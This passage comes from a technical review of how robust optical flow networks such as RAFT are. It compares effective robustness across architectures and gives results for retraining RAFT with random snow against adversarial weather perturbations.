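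Bauer and colleagues' most direct evidence about architecture comes from pairs of similar networks. Adding GMA's attention module to RAFT lowered effective robustness from 1.69 to 0.96. Adding an attention module also lowered it in two other pairs, from 1.16 to 0.49 and from 0.78 to 0.40. These differences are small but consistent in direction. The researchers suggest that attention may draw on irrelevant distant details, or may need more training data to generalize well.

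The tests showed no trade-off between accuracy and effective robustness, but this is weak evidence against one because the metric is designed to remove the link with accuracy. The strong correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data is more informative. It ranged from 0.67 for Spring to 0.99 for Sintel, so in these tests the networks that were more accurate on familiar data also tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar data.

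Effective robustness and robustness to corruptions can also rank networks differently. SEA-RAFT leads RobustSpring but generalizes slightly worse than its accuracy predicts, while RAFT does poorly on RobustSpring but generalizes better than predicted. The two studies used different weights for these networks, so training may explain part of the difference.

### Training with random snow

Schmalfuss and colleagues retrained RAFT three times from the same starting weights, with random snow in none, half or all of the Sintel final frames used for training. They tested the networks with different random snow from that used in training, and in the adversarial tests they optimized the particles against each retrained network. The table shows errors and robustness scores in pixels, except in the KITTI column, which gives the share of outliers (Fl).

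| Snowy frames | Sintel clean error | Sintel final error | KITTI outliers | Random snow | Adversarial snow | Adversarial rain | Adversarial sparks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.642 | 3.167 | 5.65% | 4.19 | 9.93 | 8.02 | 8.47 |
| Half | 1.589 | 3.155 | 5.54% | 0.91 | 3.76 | 5.96 | 5.68 |
| All | 1.551 | 3.384 | 5.69% | 0.83 | 3.48 | 5.61 | 5.49 |

Training RAFT with snow in half the frames lowered its score under adversarial snow by 62%, although the training snow was not adversarial. Its scores under adversarial rain and sparks fell by 26% and 33%. Its score under random fog barely changed, from 3.54 pixels to 3.52, plausibly because the large fog clouds have little in common with snowflakes.

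The errors on clean images also fell slightly. The drop is too small to establish that training with snow makes RAFT more accurate, since training the same network twice can give slightly different results. But RAFT became much more robust with no visible loss of accuracy. Putting snow in every frame instead of half of them added little robustness and raised the error on Sintel's final pass, so half was the better choice.

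The lower scores probably mean that RAFT learned to ignore snowflakes. The training probably kept the original ground truth, which would have penalized the network for predicting the flakes' motion.

*DA-Flow* (2026) changes the network, not only the training data. It uses features from a diffusion model, an image-generating network, adapted to degraded images. On artificially degraded frames from Sintel and Spring, it had lower errors than all the networks in the comparison. These errors are for degraded frames only, so they do not show whether the design reduces accuracy on clean ones.

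### Does robustness cost accuracy?

The snow-trained RAFT shows that robustness does not always reduce accuracy. This does not contradict the trade-off that Schrodi and colleagues observed when they trained RAFT on norm-bounded attacks, because snow and faint perturbations may exploit different weaknesses.

Bauer and colleagues summarize earlier work as showing that the trade-off weakens as perturbations become more realistic, but the kind of change to the image may matter more than its realism. The networks rank somewhat similarly under PCFA and RobustSpring's random noise, which both disturb fine texture, even though the noise is not optimized. RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer withstand adversarial snow better than FlowNet2 does, although the snow is optimized. Snow adds small moving objects, which a network that estimates detailed flow can separate from the background.

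Running PCFA on the three retrained versions of RAFT would help test this. If snow training lowers their PCFA scores too, the two kinds of robustness have something in common. If the scores stay the same or rise, an evaluator has to measure each kind separately, even for a single network.
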